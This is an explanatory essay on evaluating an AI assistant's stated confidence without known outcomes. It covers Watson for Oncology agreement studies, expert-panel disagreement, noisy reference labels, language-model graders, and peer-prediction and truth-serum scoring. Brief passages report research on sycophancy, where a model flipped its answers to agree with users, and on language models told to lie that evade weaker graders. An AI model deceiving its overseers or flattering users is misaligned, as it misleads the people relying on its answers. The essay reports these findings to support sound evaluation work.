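Most evaluations of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, measured its agreement with doctors, which is much cheaper than running a blinded test. According to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, the recommendations came entirely from the preferences of doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. An early test by Kris, Gucalp and colleagues (2015), *Assessing the performance of Watson for oncology*, took its 20 cases from two oncologists at the same hospital, where Kris was Watson's lead trainer. Targeted Oncology reports 90% agreement between Watson and the hospital's oncologists in one study and 50% in another. Even 100% agreement would have shown only that Watson reproduced the preferences of the doctors who trained it.

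Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020) reports on a Danish pilot with 31 virtual patients. About a third of Watson's recommendations matched Danish practice, a third were somewhat similar and a third were completely different. The Danish doctors blamed the differences on American guidelines and on American studies that they considered biased. They may have been right, but the agreement figure can't show whether they were, because nobody compared patient outcomes under the two sets of recommendations. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pools nine agreement studies with 2,463 patients, which makes the figure more precise, but it still measures only agreement.

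One later study, co-written by MYCIN's creator Edward Shortliffe, did use blinding. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) paired Watson's recommendations with the treatments that doctors at a Thai hospital had chosen without seeing Watson's output. The two were identical in 166 of 313 pairs. A panel of the hospital's oncologists graded the other 147 pairs without knowing which treatment was Watson's.

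An agreement study would have counted all 147 against Watson. The panel, however, rejected only the doctors' treatment in 19 pairs, and in another 18 it accepted both but preferred Watson's. It rejected only Watson's treatment in 47 pairs and both treatments in 28. Watson's recommendation was therefore unacceptable in 75 pairs and the doctors' in 47. (The paper's figure of 70% for Watson's acceptable recommendations leaves out the 19 pairs in which only Watson's was acceptable. With them it is 76%.)

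The panel defined "acceptable" as complying with the hospital's own practice, which favoured the doctors. In 2019 it also graded treatments chosen in 2017 and 2018, and it rejected some because practice had since changed. IBM paid for the study. More seriously, nobody graded the identical pairs, so any mistake Watson and the doctors shared counted as a success. The panel found both treatments unacceptable in 28 pairs, which suggests that shared mistakes were not rare.

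### What a split panel can mean

Suppose five experts read the vaccine proposal, and three say its method can produce the promised antibody level while two say it can't. How the programme officer should score the assistant depends on why the experts disagree.

The two experts who said no may not have seen a study in monkeys that the others know. She can send the study to everyone and ask them to grade again. If nobody has run such a study, the uncertainty is real, and she should not mark the assistant down for a confidence near 50%.

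One grader may have misread the dose. That is a factual error, so the person running the evaluation should correct it or let the other grades outweigh it.

The graders may also apply different standards, as the two halves of the MYCIN panel did over penicillin. If one expert requires results in monkeys and another accepts results in mice, averaging their grades produces a standard that neither holds. The evaluator should state the standard in the question or score the assistant against each standard separately.

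Finally, the question may have no single answer, as with "is this research promising?" She can then score how well the assistant predicts the range of expert opinion, but she should not call the result accuracy.

*Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) treats disagreement between experts as a direct reflection of irreducible ambiguity. But experts can also disagree because one of them made a mistake, such as misreading a dose. An evaluator who made the same assumption as the paper would excuse an assistant for being unsure about questions that have answers.

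### Votes, spreads and discussion

Majority vote turns the three-to-two split into a plain yes. An assistant that gave 60% then has a Brier score of 0.16, and one that gave 100% has a perfect 0. If they are instead scored against each of the five experts in turn, the first averages 0.24 and the second 0.40. Majority vote thus rewards certainty on questions where experts are divided. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) criticizes the same practice in medical datasets with three annotators, where a two-to-one vote and a unanimous one yield the same label. It notes that common measures, including the area under the curve, have versions that accept a probability as the reference answer.

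Grading against majority labels also makes differences in skill look smaller. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that an expert can score highly only where the reference answers are nearly certain, and may do no better than a random labeller otherwise. When experts are evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, an independent expert will match the panel's majority half the time, the same rate as random guessing. The programme officer should therefore report results for unanimous and divided questions separately.

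Scoring against the spread of expert answers preserves information about their disagreement, but the share of experts who say yes is not the probability that they are right. Five experts who are each 60% sure that the answer is yes will all vote yes. An assistant that predicts the vote perfectly would give 100%, which is far more confidence than any of them has.

*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) proposes measures that compare a system with the range of expert opinions instead of a single reference. It finds that experts often differ more from one another than AI models do from the experts' consensus. Some of this gap would appear even if the models were only as good as the experts, because a consensus is usually right more often than a single expert. If experts are right 80% of the time and err independently on yes-or-no questions, two of them agree on 68% of the questions. A majority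 of five is right 94% of the time, so a sixth expert of the same ability agrees with it on 77%. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should take each expert out of the panel in turn and measure how often she agrees with the consensus of the rest.

Discussion can correct a misread dose or bring up a study that only some graders knew. But it can also lead everyone to adopt the most senior person's opinion, and then five grades contain little more information than one. Graders can also move towards the system's answer. Tupasela and Di Nucci relay a critic's objection that an Indian study of Watson calculated agreement twice and let the oncologists change their preferred treatments. Discussion works best after everyone has graded independently, with those first grades kept on file.

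### Estimating each expert's error rate

A latent class model treats the right answer as hidden and estimates how often each expert is wrong from the pattern of agreement. In the simplest version, three experts answer several hundred yes-or-no questions, and each errs as often on true claims as on false ones. Let a₁ be the first expert's accuracy and A₁₂ the share of questions on which the first and second agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

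2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

The three pairs of experts give three such equations, which combine into

(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2A₂₃ − 1).

Suppose the first and second experts agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24, or 0.64, so the first expert is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which requires no known correct answers, gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third, provided all three do better than chance.

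The estimates then determine how much each vote counts. If the first expert says yes and the other two say no, the majority vote is no. Starting from even odds, the model gives the claim a 49% chance of being true, because one very reliable expert nearly balances two weaker ones. Fuller versions of the model allow different error rates for true and false claims.

The formula works only if experts' errors are independent, meaning that one expert's mistake on a question makes another's no more likely. Shared training makes their errors correlated. Suppose all three experts are right 80% of the time, but the first two learned from the same teacher and always give the same answer, which matches the third's on 68% of questions. The formula then estimates that the first two are 100% accurate and the third is 68% accurate. The one expert who adds independent information gets the lowest weight, and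 a system trained by the same teacher would also appear to be 100% accurate.

Choosing graders from different schools helps, as does including some claims with known answers, which would expose two supposedly infallible experts who are wrong a fifth of the time. Adding more questions is no use, because the agreement figures are already exact.

### When the reference answers are wrong

Even random errors in the reference answers distort a calibration test. Suppose that 10% of them are flipped at random. Of the claims to which an assistant correctly gives 95%, the references mark as true

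0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

The assistant looks overconfident by nine points although it has made no mistake. At the low end of the scale, claims correctly given 5% appear true 14% of the time. Only forecasts of 50% are unaffected. If the programme officer recalibrated the assistant on these references, she would make its probabilities less accurate.

Unusually high agreement with expert labels is also a warning sign. Trained pathologists differ on how to classify bone marrow cells, and *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that 94% accuracy against such labels does not mean that the output matches clinical reality 94% of the time. If the labels are yes-or-no and 10% of them are wrong, the system's true accuracy could be anything from 84% to 96%, depending on whether it disagrees with the correct labels or the wrong ones. If its errors were unrelated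 to the labels' errors, it could agree with at most 90% of the labels, so a score of 94% would mean that it had learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

An evaluator who knows the error rates can undo random errors with a surrogate scoring rule, which replaces the ordinary score with one that has the same average as if the references were right. Let S₁ be the forecast's score if the claim is true and S₀ its score if the claim is false. Let e₁ be the chance that the reference marks a true claim as false, and e₀ the chance that it marks a false claim as true. The surrogate scores are

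- reference says true: [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] ÷ (1 − e₀ − e₁)
- reference says false: [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] ÷ (1 − e₀ − e₁)

For a forecast of 95%, the Brier scores are S₁ = 0.0025 and S₀ = 0.9025. With both error rates at 10%, the surrogate scores are −0.11 and 1.015. If the claim is in fact true, the reference says so nine times in ten, and the average is

0.9 × (−0.11) + 0.1 × 1.015 = 0.0025,

exactly the score that a perfect reference would have given. If the claim is false, the average is 0.1 × (−0.11) + 0.9 × 1.015, which is 0.9025, again the right figure.

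Over many claims that each have a 95% chance of being true, the honest forecaster's expected score is 0.0475 with perfect references and 0.1285 with the flawed ones. A forecaster who lowered her answer to 86% would score 0.1204 against the flawed references and appear better. The surrogate rule removes this reward for predicting the graders' mistakes.

The correction makes individual scores vary more, by a factor of 1.25 here and 2.5 if both error rates are 30%, so the test needs more cases. It also fails if the assumed error rates are wrong. If the references were flipped only 5% of the time and the programme officer corrected for 10%, the forecaster's average score would be about −0.003, better than a perfect score. The correction also assumes that errors are no more common on hard claims, or on claims that the assistant also gets wrong. Expert panels probably violate both conditions to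 some degree, so she should calculate the score under several plausible error rates and check whether her conclusion changes.

### Language models as graders

Expert time is expensive, so evaluators increasingly use one language model to grade another. This works well on short factual questions that come with a reference answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compares several automatic graders with four people who judged 450 answers. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when two graders always agree. Kappa was 0.83 to 0.86 between pairs of people, and 0.80 to 0.85 between a language model and the same people. It was close to 0 for some popular methods that count overlapping words or compare numerical representations of the text, mostly because the pass mark was badly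 chosen.

The same researchers show why the kind of grading error matters more than the amount. Errors unrelated to a model's confidence pull the measured discrimination towards 0.5 without favouring any method, but errors related to confidence can change how the methods rank. For example, one common confidence measure multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so longer answers get lower confidence. A common word-overlap grader also gives longer answers lower scores. Because both penalise length, the confidence measure looks better than it is. Under that kind of grading, counting the characters in an answer was a competitive way to predict correctness, but it came last when language models were the graders.

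Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MCQA-Eval*, are less optimistic about language models as graders. They cite research in which these graders preferred longer answers, or answers from themselves and similar models, and other work that put automatic graders' accuracy at only about 85% on some popular datasets. If those errors were random, claims correctly given a 95% probability would be graded as right about 82% of the time. Liu and colleagues also show that the same model can grade the same answer differently when asked again. The findings on length are compatible with those of Santilli and colleagues, who found language models the least biased of the graders they tested, since the models could still have some bias. Santilli and colleagues also used questions with short answers, and a grader has more scope to reward length in a two-page assessment of a grant.

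Liu and colleagues avoid the need for a grader by using multiple-choice questions, where the correct option is already known. They treat each option as if the model had written it and measure the confidence that a method assigns to it. However, the options may be unlike anything the model would write, and few questions about vaccine proposals come with options and an answer key.

Graders may also share errors with the system they grade. An invented study can read as fluently as a real one, and a grader who sees only the text cannot tell them apart. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) tested small open models and combined text features such as length and hedging to detect fabrications, but the area under the curve never exceeded 0.70. Adding graders who make the same errors helps little, and their agreement would mislead a latent class model just as the two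 experts with one teacher did. The foundation should use a grader from a different developer, let it look up sources, and hide the assistant's stated confidence from it.

People should also grade a random sample blind. If the model grades 10 of 100 answers wrongly, its true error rate is probably between 5% and 18%. The programme officer should compare its error rates on confident and hesitant answers, and on long and short ones, because a difference will bias the calibration test.

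### A panel for the foundation

The programme officer has assessments of 60 rejected proposals graded by five people who neither built the assistant nor sit on the funding panel. Each proposal has four assessments of the same defined claim, each giving a probability and brief reasons. One is from the assistant, two are from experienced reviewers, and one is from a doctoral student, who has the same role as the medical student in the MYCIN test. If all five graders grade every assessment, they produce 1,200 grades. If that is too many, she should assign fewer graders to each proposal and keep all 60 proposals, because extra graders, like repeated runs, do not add cases.

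Blinding is harder now than in 1979, when a prescription was a list of drugs, because graders may recognize a language model's prose. An assistant editor therefore puts all four assessments into the same template, at the same length. At the end, the graders guess which assessment came from the machine. If they are right much more often than one time in four, the blinding has failed, and the evaluators should disclose this when they report the test.

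Before opening the assessments, each grader works alone and writes down her own probability for the claim and the standard she applied. This recovers the 60% that a unanimous vote would hide, and prevents the first number she reads from influencing her own. She then marks each assessment as acceptable or not. The graders discuss only the cases where they disagree, and record whether the cause was a missing fact, a slip, a difference in standards or a question without a single answer. The programme officer scores the assistant on the first grades, changing them only where a grader admits a slip, and reports the post-discussion grades alongside them.

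She also mixes in some finished projects without saying which they are, and leaves out any that a grader recognises. She uses these projects to check whether the graders' probabilities are calibrated and to estimate error rates for the surrogate scoring rule. The rates may be too low for rejected proposals if funded projects are easier to judge.

Each grader sees ten of the 60 proposals again some weeks later, in a different order. If she slips independently each time at a rate e, she will contradict herself on a fraction 2e(1 − e) of the repeats. Nine contradictions across the five graders' 50 repeats would therefore suggest a slip rate of about 10%. Their full error rate is probably higher, because repeats don't reveal errors that come from a mistaken belief the grader holds both times.

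## Scoring judgements against other judgements

Nobody will learn whether the graders were right about a rejected proposal, so the programme officer cannot pay careful graders more than careless ones. A grader who dislikes giving bad news can call every proposal promising, and no result will show that she was wrong. Economists and psychologists have designed scores that work without a known outcome by comparing each person's report with other people's.

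### Peer prediction

The simplest scheme would pay two reviewers whenever they agree. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) explain why this encourages dishonesty in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, using an example about products that works equally well for grants. Suppose half of proposals are strong and half are weak, and reviewers like 85% of the strong ones and 45% of the weak ones. A reviewer who dislikes a proposal should conclude that it is probably weak. But there is still a 54% chance that the next reviewer will like it, so if she is paid only for agreeing, she will claim to like it.

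Under peer prediction, she still reports only her opinion. The organiser uses it to calculate the probability that a second reviewer will report a favourable opinion, then scores that probability against the second reviewer's report with a proper scoring rule. The probability is 54% if she reports an unfavourable opinion and 71% if she reports a favourable one. She believes the true figure is 54%, so her expected score is higher if she reports honestly. With the logarithmic rule, her expected score is −0.69 if she tells the truth and −0.75 if she lies.

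Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no reviewer can expect to gain by lying if the others are honest. This assumes that the organiser knows how common strong proposals are and how often reviewers like strong and weak ones, and that the reviewers accept those figures. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these figures from past ratings. The organiser can also multiply all payments by a constant, which can make careful reading worth the effort or outweigh a limited conflict of interest.

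The same rule has other equilibria, though. If every reviewer always reports a favourable opinion, each scores ln(0.71), or −0.34. Honest reviewers average −0.63, so reviewers would score higher if they all agreed to report favourable opinions without reading the proposals. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters could collude to raise their payments.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for the organiser to know any probabilities in advance. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of the respondents will give each answer. The answer then earns

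ln(actual share ÷ predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

Suppose 30% of a large group of reviewers say the vaccine will reach its antibody target, and everyone predicted that 20% would say so. Reviewers who said yes score ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.41. Those who said no score ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80), or about −0.13. Each reviewer also loses about 0.03 for predicting 20% instead of 30%.

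Honesty pays because people's own opinions are evidence about how common those opinions are. Suppose all the reviewers start out thinking it equally likely that 10% or 50% of them will say yes. A reviewer who privately thinks yes should now lean towards the higher figure and expect 43% to agree with her. One who thinks no should expect only 24% to say yes. If everyone else is honest, these are their expected scores for the answer:

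| Private opinion | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.20 | −0.19 |
| No | −0.45 | 0.03 |

The reviewer who thinks the answer is yes expects to be in the minority but still scores best by saying so. Prelec presents this as the method's main advantage over rewarding agreement.

The proof assumes a very large number of respondents who share the same starting beliefs. In a panel of five, each grader's own answer moves the actual share by 20 percentage points, so she can noticeably affect the figure used to score her. Witkowski and Parkes published a version for small groups in 2012, but it handles only questions with two possible answers.

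Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist. The score heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying participants according to their scores made their answers more truthful. This is good evidence that the method can discourage bluffing. But people know whether they recognise a name, while a reviewer's honest opinion about a vaccine can be wrong.

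### When the surprising answer is wrong

Prelec and other researchers later used the same comparison to choose answers. Their "surprisingly popular" rule selects the answer that more people gave than the group predicted, even if most people gave a different one.

Suppose that 30% of the reviewers have read an unpublished study in which the vaccine worked in monkeys. They say yes, but predict that only 40% will agree, because they know few people have seen the study. The others have never heard of it, say no, and predict that 15% will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 20%, which is less than the actual 30%, so yes is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it. If the study is sound, the rule has selected the right answer even though most reviewers said no.

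If the study's data were fabricated but the same reviewers had read the study and believed it, every answer and prediction would be the same as before. The rule would again select yes, and this time it would be wrong. A surprisingly common answer shows that some people have, or think they have, information that others lack, but it doesn't show whether that information is true.

### Reciprocal scoring

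*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for scoring forecasts, including forecasts about policies that nobody will adopt. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into two groups that cannot communicate, and asks each forecaster to predict the other group's median forecast. A forecaster earns more the closer her prediction is to that median. If she expects the other group to research the question carefully, her best strategy is to do the same.

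Karger and colleagues show how scoring forecasters against each other could go wrong, using an example in which three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. All three could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, because anyone who deviates loses the prize. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious work, and believes that serious work leads to a single answer, only the last equilibrium remains.

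Information that one forecaster has and others lack is harder to reward. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because 50 people who each have an independent 10% chance of finding an article have only a 0.5% chance of all missing it. But widely known facts can still have too much influence. Suppose everyone knows that trials of this kind usually vaccinate 20 volunteers, and one forecaster's own research points to 50. If she trusts both figures equally, her honest estimate is 35. But she expects the other forecasters to stay closer to 20 because they have not seen her research. In a version of Karger and colleagues' model with this shared starting point, she would report 30 if all the forecasters cared equally about being right and about matching the others. If they cared only about matching, everyone would report 20.

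In the main experiment, 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021 forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. The researchers promised $100 each to the five best forecasters in two of the groups. One group knew it would be scored against the actual outcomes, and the other knew it would be scored on how close its forecasts were to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. A control group knew that its winners would be drawn at random.

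| Group | People | Median error of central estimates | Median error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The errors are in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, and lower is better. Reciprocal scoring matched ordinary scoring on the central estimates (p = 0.40) and did slightly worse on the second measure (p = 0.03). This is encouraging for central estimates but provides little evidence about calibration, because the second measure adds up the squared distance between each percentile and the outcome, so a forecaster could improve her expected score by giving the same number for all five percentiles. The participants also predicted a panel of experts instead of one another, so the experiment did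 not test whether a group would settle on a low-effort answer.

In a second study, two teams of a dozen excellent forecasters predicted each other's estimates of American COVID-19 deaths. They gave a figure for the existing situation and one for each of 13 policies or packages of policies, assuming the government adopted it immediately. This wording makes the forecasts causal rather than just conditional. The teams converged on recommendations the researchers consider sound in hindsight, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies the government did not adopt.

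*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued for using reciprocal scoring on threats to human survival, but said the gains might be modest and limited to the next one to five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried it that year. Superforecasters and specialists estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 and predicted each other's estimates. The median superforecaster put it at 1% and the median specialist at 6%, and months of discussion changed few minds. A superforecaster could score well by predicting the specialists' 6% while still believing 1%, so the scores could not show which group was right.

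### Language models scored by their peers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to written answers. A third model, which they call the expert, estimates how probable the second model's answer is, both before and after it reads the first model's answer. The first model's score is

ln P(second answer | first answer) − ln P(second answer).

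An informative answer should make other models' answers easier to predict. The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to score, because it does not have to judge which answer is right.

The researchers tested the method on 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, using the correct answers only to check the results. Across subjects, the scores were positively correlated with accuracy, and larger models scored higher than smaller ones. The method also detected deception when the researchers told some copies of a model to lie. It worked even when the participants were over 100 times the size of the expert, whereas ordinary grading by a language model did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the grader's size. The proofs cover a participant that lies alone, not several that coordinate. The scores also rank models but don't show whether their stated confidence is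 calibrated.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum to train a model that tended to change its answers under pressure from users. They sampled a group of answers to each true-or-false question, along with a prediction of how the group would answer, and rewarded each answer by its truth serum score, without using the correct answers. The share of answers that flipped under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The training probably helped because the model could already answer many of the questions correctly but had been giving wrong answers to agree with users. Mytsyk and colleagues point out that the method is meant to elicit the model's own belief, which may be false.

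In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit from using the surprisingly popular rule to choose answers. They collected 125 answers per question from five open models and compared this rule with four others, including majority vote. No rule consistently beat a single answer, and on forecasting questions none did better than chance. The models were better at predicting what other models would say than at identifying what was true.

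On expert-level questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The people who built the exam had rejected questions that leading models answered correctly, so when a question has only two options, models will usually agree on the wrong one. The forecasting result is more relevant to the foundation, because nobody selected the forecasting questions for the models' mistakes.

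These findings are compatible because the studies used the scores for different purposes. Qiu and colleagues compared models that differed greatly in ability or honesty, and averaged over many questions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried to identify the right answer to each question from the answers of models that often made the same mistakes.

### Respondents with the same errors

Shared mistakes are common even among models from different developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right less often than the best single model (84.3% of questions against 90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more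 accurate models. An evaluator who uses only the best models may therefore get less independent evidence than she expects.

Asking one model repeatedly is worse, because the model can repeat its own error. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined nine errors by a DeepSeek model and eight by Anthropic's Sonnet, and sampled three more answers to each question from the same model. All three new answers repeated the error in four of the nine DeepSeek cases and two of the eight Sonnet cases.

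*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that averaging numerical estimates has the same limit. If every model's estimate is too high by 10 for a shared reason, and the estimates also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5, one estimate has a typical error of 11.2, and the average of a thousand still has an error of 10.

Agreement between different models can help identify correct answers in mathematics. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took twelve answers from one model to each problem in a mathematics competition. The answer that other models supported was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the first model's most common answer. Competition problems have many possible wrong answers, so mistakes tend to produce different answers, while correct reasoning leads to the same one. Agreement is weaker evidence for a yes-or-no claim, such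 as one about a vaccine, because everyone who is mistaken gives the same wrong answer.

### What the proposed remedies can fix

Multi-task mechanisms avoid rewarding reviewers who all give the same answer without reading the proposals. Across many proposals, they measure how often two reviewers agree about the same proposal and subtract how often their opinions of two different proposals match. In the peer prediction example, these rates are 62.5% and 54.5% for honest reviewers, who therefore score 8 points. Reviewers who always say yes score zero because both rates are 100%.

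This scoring does not help if the reviewers share a bad reason for their verdicts. Suppose two copies of an assistant both approve the half of the proposals with the smoothest prose. Their verdicts match 100% of the time on the same proposal and 50% of the time on different proposals. Their score is the difference, 50 points, which is more than six times the honest reviewers' score.

Recruiting diverse respondents is a better remedy for shared errors. Qiu and colleagues prove that a large and varied pool makes honesty nearly an equilibrium even when participants start with different beliefs. But models with different names and developers can still make the same mistakes, so an evaluator should measure the overlap on questions with known answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong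 answer, counting only cases where at least one of them is wrong. If two models each miss 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions independently, the figure should be about 11%. If 15 of the 20 questions each model misses are the same, it is 60%.

Hidden questions with known answers can directly show that respondents are agreeing for a bad reason, as the invented brand names exposed bluffing. The programme officer can reuse 20 of the finished projects from her graders' test as hidden questions. If the two copies judge by smooth prose, and smooth prose has nothing to do with success, they have less than a 1% chance of getting 16 or more right. These questions also give respondents a reason to aim for the truth instead of the prevailing opinion, as long as they cannot tell which questions have known answers.

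### Choosing between peer scores and a panel

Peer scores are most useful when many people answer many similar questions and have some reason to distort their answers. A funder with hundreds of outside reviewers could use a multi-task score to identify the ones who approve everything. Reciprocal scoring is worth the effort for an important question that will never resolve, such as what a policy would have achieved, if the funder can recruit forecasters with good records on questions that did resolve.

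For 60 rejected proposals and five graders, a plain expert panel is better than the truth serum, which needs a larger group. Experts who explain their grades to each other may also discover that some of them relied on a fabricated study. The programme officer can still borrow part of the truth serum method by asking each grader how many of the other four will say yes. If yes is more common than the graders predicted, she should ask those who said yes what they know.

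She can use Qiu and colleagues' method to compare several assistants on more answers than her experts can read, but only after she has used finished projects to confirm that better answers score higher. She should not count copies of the assistant as separate respondents. If she asks the assistant to predict the panel's median, she should report the result as skill at predicting the panel, not as accuracy.

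## Testing what the confidence does to decisions

Even if the assistant has passed every test so far, and 70% of the claims it rates 70% likely come true, the foundation's panel may still choose worse projects with its help. A reviewer may think that 70% means the team will meet 70% of its milestones. She may follow the number even where she knows better, or ignore it. Or she may read it correctly but set the wrong cutoff, for example by rejecting every project below 50% when a 20% chance of a vaccine would have been worth the money.

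Better forecasts do not guarantee better results. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a business where AI support made forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but sales fell. The programme officer therefore has to test the panel's decisions as well as the assistant's probabilities.

### Net benefit

Net benefit is a score for decisions. It starts from an action threshold t, the lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile:

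net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t/(1 − t).

Here n is the number of cases, a true positive is a case where someone acted and was right to, and a false positive is a case where someone acted unnecessarily.

The threshold expresses how bad one mistake is compared with the other. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. Her threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so she considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The threshold can also be calculated from how bad each mistake is. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains that if a miss is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or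 20%.

The foundation might use its assistant to screen proposals, so that the panel reads only the flagged ones in full. If the panel would read ten proposals to find one that will succeed, its threshold is 10%. Out of 1,000 proposals, 100 would succeed, and the assistant flags 80 of those and 270 others. The net benefit is

80/1,000 − 270/1,000 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05.

This is as good as finding 50 of the successful proposals without reading any others. Reading all 1,000 gives 0.10 − 0.90 × 1/9 = 0, the same as reading none.

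Which of two assistants is better can depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Assistant A flags | Net benefit of A | Assistant B flags | Net benefit of B | Acting on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 successes, 270 others | 0.050 | 60 successes, 135 others | 0.045 | 0 |
| 30% | 40 successes, 60 others | 0.014 | 45 successes, 35 others | 0.030 | −0.286 |

Both assistants could be perfectly calibrated. A is better for choosing which proposals to read, where a mistake wastes an afternoon. B is better for a more expensive step with a 30% threshold, such as a site visit. Using the wrong threshold also reduces net benefit. If the panel's threshold is 10% but it reads only the proposals that A puts at 30% or more, its net benefit is 0.033, a third less than it could have been.

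Vickers and colleagues point out that a model can rank cases well and still do harm. Dividing all its probabilities by ten would leave the area under the curve unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would be told 4% and decline the biopsy. When people disagree about the threshold probability for acting, the evaluator can calculate net benefit over a range of thresholds. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* does this from 5% to 30%. A missed cancer counts as much as 19 unnecessary referrals at the 5% threshold and 2.3 at the 30% threshold.

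### What readers make of the number

These calculations assume that people act on the assistant's probabilities as written. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), tested how well a model's answers convey its confidence to readers. The researchers measured the confidence of three older models from token probabilities, which they did not show to the readers. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The area under the curve was 0.75 to 0.78 for the token probabilities but about 0.6 for the readers, who mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

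In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that said the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The researchers then selected the trials in which this wording happened to match the token probabilities. On those trials, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little if the reader cannot find a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

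*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which showing confidence scores made people more willing to accept high-confidence advice than low-confidence advice. Their decisions were no better, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. But *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a medical study in which AI advice led to more accurate diagnoses when it came with confidence scores.

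The evidence on hedging is also mixed. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites research finding that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduce people's reliance on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty* cites an experiment in which hedging made people accept less advice without making them more accurate. Both results are possible if hedging makes readers more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike.

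In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer about plant care, a calculation or a drug dose. The answer came with no indicator, a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent bubble, sources, or sources with matching language. Across the displays that showed confidence, people rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. The differences between displays were also small, and they disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured impressions after a single answer, so it shows little about how a panel would use hundreds of such numbers.

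Interviews by the same researchers suggest one reason for the weak effect. Some of the eight interviewees took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. The foundation should define the number on the screen and test whether reviewers understand it before they use it.

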